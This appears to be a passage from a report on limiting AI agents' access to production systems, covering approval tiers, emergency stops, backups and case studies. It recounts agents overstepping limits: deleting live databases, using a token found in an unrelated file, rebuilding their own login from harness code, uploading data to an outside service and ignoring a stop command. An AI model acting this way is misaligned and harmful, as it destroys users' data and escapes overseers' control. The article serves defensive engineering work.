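5. If the risk score is high or production is behaving abnormally, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. A drain that is safe on a quiet night may need approval when the region's traffic is at its peak.
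6. Actus carries out the drain and keeps checking whether it succeeded. If the alert continues, AI Operator investigates again.

An open incident can justify acting without justifying the specific action requested, so an action based on a wrong diagnosis could pass every check. Downgrading requests saves engineers' attention for unusual cases, but many of those cases will arrive during a large outage, when they are busiest. Google hasn't reported how often Actus downgrades a request or allows a harmful one.

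Engineers also have an emergency stop, the "Red Button". It can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once. Like the other checks, it has to work without the agent's cooperation. In an incident Yan recounts, a safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

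An emergency stop can't reverse what has already happened, and pausing a repair halfway may leave the system in a worse state. Someone also has to notice the problem in time. Google's rate limits slow down a series of harmful actions, but they can't help if the first one deletes the orders table. Claude Code has an automatic emergency stop, which returns the session to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

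### How many approvals to keep

The argument for more approvals is that someone remains responsible for each change and may notice a problem that no rule anticipated, but this depends on that person reading the request. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Adding routine human review would therefore have stopped about 5% of the commands the classifier missed.

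Requiring fewer approvals speeds up repairs and lets engineers give each request more attention, but it makes safety depend more on classifiers and rules. The independent tests show that classifiers can do very badly when nobody has stated the limits of a task. The evidence therefore favours automating changes that are easy to reverse, within permissions narrow enough that a harmful action the classifier misses does little damage. A person should decide when an action is irreversible, affects a critical system or isn't supported by current evidence. As with the other restrictions, something outside the agent has to enforce this division.

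### What an approver needs to see

Better information helps people make better decisions. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of an approval request, each shown to 20 volunteers.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
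| Also the user's original limits and a full history | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The better layout may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either layout.

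The researchers recommend that an approval request show the original restriction word for word, the exact action, and its combined effect with earlier steps. The request should link each claim to its evidence and state what information is missing. The exact action should come from the system's records, because an agent's summary may be wrong. For a production system, the approver also needs to know whether the change can be undone.

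Suppose Maya has asked the shop's agent to fix a slow checkout without interrupting payments. A useful approval request might look like this:

```
Your limit:   "Don't interrupt payments"
Action:       Restart production server 2, once
Effect:       Server 2 goes offline for about 60 seconds;
              14 payments in progress will fail
Evidence:     Memory at 97%, measured at 11:04 pm [open chart]
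Not checked:  Whether the other servers can take the extra traffic
Undo:         The server will come back, but the failed payments won't
```

Here Maya can see that the restart would break her own limit, so she can tell the agent to stop sending new payments to the server and wait for the 14 existing payments to finish. The restart would have looked routine if the prompt had been only "Restart server 2?"

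## Would these restrictions have prevented the failures on record?

AI agents have already deleted live databases and interrupted services, and several of the people involved have published detailed accounts. From these, we can judge roughly what difference each of the four restrictions would have made.

### Engineers' access in an agent's hands

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report relayed by WIXX, a US radio station. Engineers had reportedly let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database reports that Amazon disputes this account.

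Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the event extremely limited and says no customer inquired about it. But a misconfigured role is itself a failure of least privilege. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Both accounts describe too much access, though they disagree about whom to blame. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

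The newspaper also reported a second outage, which The Decoder links to another assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that this outage affected AWS is entirely false. Too little information is public to tell whether the restrictions would have prevented it.

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* gives the fullest account of a deletion. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' work. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to add a new website to the Terraform setup that managed the platform. The agent advised keeping the two separate, but sharing one setup would save $5 to $10 a month.

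Grigorev had recently changed computers and left behind Terraform's state file, its record of which resources exist. Terraform therefore started building everything again. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and then gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying it would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

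The command deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers, along with the database's automated snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded his support contract to get help quickly, which added about 10% to his bill.

### The token at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy, when it found that a credential didn't match. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk on which the hosting company Railway stored the data. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it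 to send Railway a single request, which deleted the production database and its volume backups in nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as people arrived to collect their cars. Three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

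Crane and Railway describe the token differently. Crane says PocketOS created it to add and remove web domains, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token covered the whole account and that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

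The two accounts differ less than they first seem to. According to both, the token the agent found could delete the live database. Crane was apparently wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment, and one limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, and Crane complains mostly about what it can do there. Abdelwahab mentions no way to restrict an ordinary project token to managing domains, so one created to manage production's domains could probably still have deleted the production database.

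PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked. Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This account, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The account does confirm that the rules were in the agent's context and didn't prevent the deletion.

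### A live database used as scratch space

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma may need a shadow database to do this, which is an empty scratch copy where it replays past changes. The agent supplied the live database's address for the shadow database.

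Madden (2026), who leads Prisma's engineering team, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of each run without asking. All 22 tables lost their contents, including the site's users and reviews. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder of changes that lacked two of the tables, so those two disappeared entirely. The agent noticed within minutes, stopped and told the developer. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other copies, but the site needed rebuilding.

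### The television series

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who said the production company had given the agent access to its server, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026). *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the show needs a new edit and won't appear until 2027.

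TV4 was investigating a problem with its own programme, so its finding isn't independent. But the only evidence against that finding is anonymous, which isn't enough to count the case as an agent failure. The case does count as a backup failure, because TV4 says a backup failed.

### Microsoft's four internal failures

Microsoft describes four failures of Azure SRE Agent, none of which involved an attacker.

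- After its GitHub login expired, the agent used its harness's source code to arrange a new one. Microsoft reports no misuse of the tokens it stored.
- An alert contained a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for interpreting images. It did have open internet access, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service. This was only a test image, but a customer's screenshot could have reached the same unvetted company, and nobody can recall an upload.
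- While reading a customer's code, the agent found a credential that someone had saved there. It quoted the credential in its findings and stored it in memory, with a note never to use it. The secret also spread to sub-agents. Deleting the copies might not be enough, and the safe remedy is to replace the credential.
- The agent had permission to shut down virtual machines, and it shut one down after a logging failure had cut its safety checks short. Microsoft doesn't report what this interrupted or how long recovery took.

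### The failures against the restrictions

For each entry in the table, we assume that the company had properly enforced that one restriction and changed nothing else. "Depends" means a design choice would determine the result.

| Failure | Read-only default | Own identity | Sandbox | Plan-based permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer outage | Stops | Depends | Misses | Probably stops |
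| Course platform deleted | Stops | Depends | Misses | Depends |
| PocketOS database deleted | Misses | Misses | Probably stops | Depends |
| Live database used as scratch space | Stops | Misses | Probably stops | Depends |
| Agent arranged its own login | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses |
| Image sent to an outside service | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses |
| Secret saved to memory | Misses | Limits | Misses | Misses |
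| Virtual machine shut down | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The read-only default is marked "Stops" in four cases, but in all four someone wanted the agent to change something. Grigorev wanted the duplicates gone, and Microsoft's agent had instructions to shut machines down. Neither agent could have done its job with read-only access, so a person would have had to decide how much more access to grant. The possible damage would then have depended on that decision.

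At PocketOS, a read-only default would have failed for another reason. Even if the agent's own account had been read-only, Railway would have authorized the request based on the token the agent found.

A separate identity would have helped with Cost Explorer and the course platform only if its permissions had been narrower. Capping the agent at the engineer's permissions would not have been enough, because Amazon's engineer had too many and Grigorev owned everything. An identity limited to the new website's resources could not have deleted the course database. The entry for the memorised secret is "Limits" because Microsoft's caller roles can control who sees a memory but don't stop the agent from saving it.

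A service can also apply stricter rules to agents if it can recognise them. Since version 6.15, when Prisma detects an agent, it refuses to run its most destructive commands until a person consents. That wouldn't have helped Railway, which received a valid token and treated the request like any other.

The sandbox entry for PocketOS is right only if the sandbox would have left out the token or blocked Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. Neither is certain. A filter that recognises credential files by name might have missed a token in an unrelated file, and the agent may have needed the API for its work on staging. In the Prisma case, a sandbox with its own scratch database would have prevented the wipe if its network rules had blocked the live database. The wipe could still have happened if the developer had opened that connection to let the agent inspect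 real data.

The sandbox is most effective against two of Microsoft's failures. Keeping the harness and the real credentials outside the sandbox prevents the agent from rebuilding its login, and a network allowlist blocks the upload. The sandbox doesn't prevent the Cost Explorer or course platform failures, where the agents were supposed to work on live resources.

Whether plan-based permission works depends on what the system compares with the plan. Suppose Grigorev had approved "run `terraform destroy` to remove the duplicates". A check on the command would have allowed it, but a check on each resource would have blocked deletion of the course database. `prisma migrate diff` looks like a read, so an approver could easily accept it, but a check at the database would have detected an attempt to drop tables. At PocketOS, a plan confined to staging would have excluded the production volume,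 but only Railway could have enforced it against a request sent directly to its API.

"Delete and recreate the environment" would have stood out in a plan for Cost Explorer, and a second engineer might well have asked what would go offline. The entry is only "Probably stops" because reviewers often approve dangerous actions. A plan would have caught the virtual machine shutdown only if it had required current evidence, as risk-based approval does.

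### Two routes to the same deletion

When the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletions. Anyone who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately.

Microsoft found a similar gap in its own agent. Reviewing an agent's list of tools is unlikely to reveal such gaps, since a shell or a general web request can do the same things as many tools. It is safer to start from the effect, such as deleting a volume, and list every interface and credential that can produce it. The control then belongs in the service that performs the deletion, because every deletion request reaches it. Railway did this after the incident by adding the 48-hour delay to its API.

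### A code change that deploys itself

As in Goel's example, an agent can also change production through a deployment pipeline, without calling any production tool. Many companies use continuous deployment, in which the pipeline starts automatically after someone merges code, so the agent only has to get its code merged.

Suppose the shop's agent opens a pull request that tidies up the orders code. The request includes a database migration that deletes an apparently unused column. Maya skims the change and merges it. The pipeline runs the migration with an administrator's account and deletes the column. The agent had read-only access to production throughout, and no plan-based check applied because the agent made no calls to production.

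Hosting platforms can leave this route open even when they restrict others. A Railway administrator can restrict an environment so that other members can't see its logs, settings or variables. Those members can still trigger a deployment with `git push`, so an agent working for one of them could replace the live program without being able to read its logs.

Amazon's retail business may offer an example. It held a meeting in March after a series of outages of its website and app, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). Internal documents seen by two news organisations originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It is unclear from the public evidence whether AI-written code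 caused any of the outages.

Code review is often the last check on this route, and it may be weakening. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review software, described AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review but would have crashed the company's production database.

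A company can separate permission to merge from permission to deploy, at least for changes that could destroy data. This is easier if the pipeline can recognise those changes. Madden writes that Prisma 8 gives every operation in a migration a machine-readable label of additive, widening, data or destructive. A pipeline could run additive changes automatically and hold destructive ones for a person. The agent must not be able to edit the pipeline's rules or approve its own pull request, or it could remove the check.

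Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure. A migration runs only if the database is at the expected version. According to Madden, this stops a migration from running on the wrong database. However, the check does not seem to distinguish a test database from a production one if both are at the same version.

### Changes that a team can undo

Some harmful changes will pass every check, so a team also needs to be able to reverse them. For code, the team can keep the previous release ready and send a small share of customers to the new one first. If the error rate for those customers rises, a program outside the agent's control returns them to the old release. With 1% of customers on the new release, a broken checkout loses far fewer orders than if everyone had switched at once.

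Rolling back the code doesn't restore the database's old structure. Suppose release 43 renames a column from `total` to `amount`. If the team goes back to release 42, the checkout will fail because the older code still reads `total`. The team can avoid this by adding `amount` in release 43 while still filling in `total`, then deleting `total` a few weeks later. This takes more work and duplicates data in the meantime, but either release can run safely.

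Delaying deletions, as Railway does, gives people time to notice a mistake. PocketOS noticed immediately, so 48 hours would have been ample. A company that wouldn't miss a table until the end of the month would need a longer delay.

A delay protects against an agent only if the agent's credential can't cancel it. Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but he acknowledges that someone can still remove it from the command line. An accident is therefore less likely but still possible. An agent may even learn from a safeguard how to bypass it. Madden points out that when Prisma's older warnings blocked an automated run, the error message named the option that would bypass them.

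### Backups under a separate identity

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both had backups, but the operation that deleted each database also made its backups inaccessible to the customer. According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway recovered the data anyway. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. Both businesses therefore depended on a provider being willing to search for copies they couldn't see.

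A safer arrangement puts the backups in a separate account with its own identity.

1. A backup program, which the agent can't control, reads the production database with a read-only credential.
2. It writes the copy to storage in the separate account. No production credential can delete or overwrite anything there.
3. The storage refuses to delete a copy before a fixed date, such as 30 days after its creation.
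4. A named administrator, using a login that exists nowhere on the production systems, can restore a copy.

An agent that obtained every credential on the production system could still destroy the live database, but not the earlier copies. Keeping those copies requires extra storage and creates another full set of customers' data to protect.

Backups also need testing, as TV4's failed backup shows. Grigorev now tests his automatically. Every night at about 3 am, a program creates a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that it works. It then stops the new database, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. If production fails, he has a recent replacement ready to start. The new backups are outside Terraform's control, so another `terraform destroy` shouldn't remove them. But he doesn't describe putting them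 in a separate account, so an agent with broad enough AWS access might still be able to delete them.

Even a working nightly backup can be almost a day old. Grigorev's last scheduled one was about 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database. A shop that can't risk losing a day's orders needs more frequent copies, or a continuous record of changes stored in the separate account. Backups also don't prevent or undo disclosure, so they wouldn't have helped with the uploaded image or the memorised secret.

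### What a rate limit has to count

Crane criticises Railway for having no rate limit on destructive operations. A limit on the number of requests would not have prevented the PocketOS failure, because the agent needed only one request.

Such a limit could have helped Grigorev. `terraform destroy` is a single command, but Terraform carries it out as a series of deletion requests to AWS. If AWS had allowed only one deletion every ten minutes, Grigorev might have noticed that his site was down before the database was deleted. The limit would also have slowed legitimate clean-up, which would annoy an engineer removing 50 test servers.

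A limit meant to prevent single large actions has to count what each action affects. The shop could let its agent delete up to 100 rows without approval and require a person to approve anything more, including deleting a table. Madden describes a related check in Prisma 8, which can reject a `DELETE` command that doesn't specify which rows to delete. The check applies only to queries that pass through Prisma, and Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a program with the database's credentials from connecting directly. The database or a gateway in front of it therefore has to enforce any limit that the agent must not be able to bypass.

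### How far to trust incident reports

These cases are good evidence that particular failures can happen. They can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because a deleted database is much more likely to be reported than a session in which an agent restarted the right server. Companies also have reasons to keep failures private, so the true number could be much higher than the number reported.

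No source counts uneventful runs to compare with the failures. The nearest figure comes from Microsoft, which says it has deployed more than 1,300 of its Azure SRE Agents on its own services and that they have mitigated more than 35,000 incidents. Dividing the four failures by 35,000 would not give a meaningful failure rate, because Microsoft chose the four as examples, at least one came from an early test, and the 35,000 are successes rather than attempts.

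Many accounts come from people with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers, Railway was defending its platform, and Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma. Admissions that go against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. For example, Grigorev said the incident was his fault, and Railway said its API allowed immediate deletion.

People can also be wrong about what an agent did. In May 2026, the forum post *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reported that Railway's own agent had erased a customer's production database. Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so the agent had proposed the deletion but the platform had never carried it out. An incident count based on the post's title would include a deletion that apparently never happened.

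Incident tallies can add errors. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, says that Grigorev lost the data, although he had recovered it a week earlier. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* lists three reports of the July deletion, but they all appear to derive from one Reddit post rather than confirm it independently. One of them dates the deletion to early August, after Antipov had published an account of it.

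Vendors' surveys and studies need similar caution. Nolan cites CodeRabbit's finding that AI-written pull requests had about 1.7 times as many issues as human ones, and the security company Apiiro's finding that developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues. Both companies sell products that detect such problems. Their figures also include code flaws that may never cause an outage or delete data.

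Another weakness of the table of restrictions is that nobody has rerun these incidents with the restrictions in place. A blocked agent might have stopped, asked for help or found another route, and Microsoft's agent did find another route when its GitHub login expired. A company could get better evidence from its own systems by recording every production change its agents attempt, including blocked ones, and checking how many caused harm or would have.
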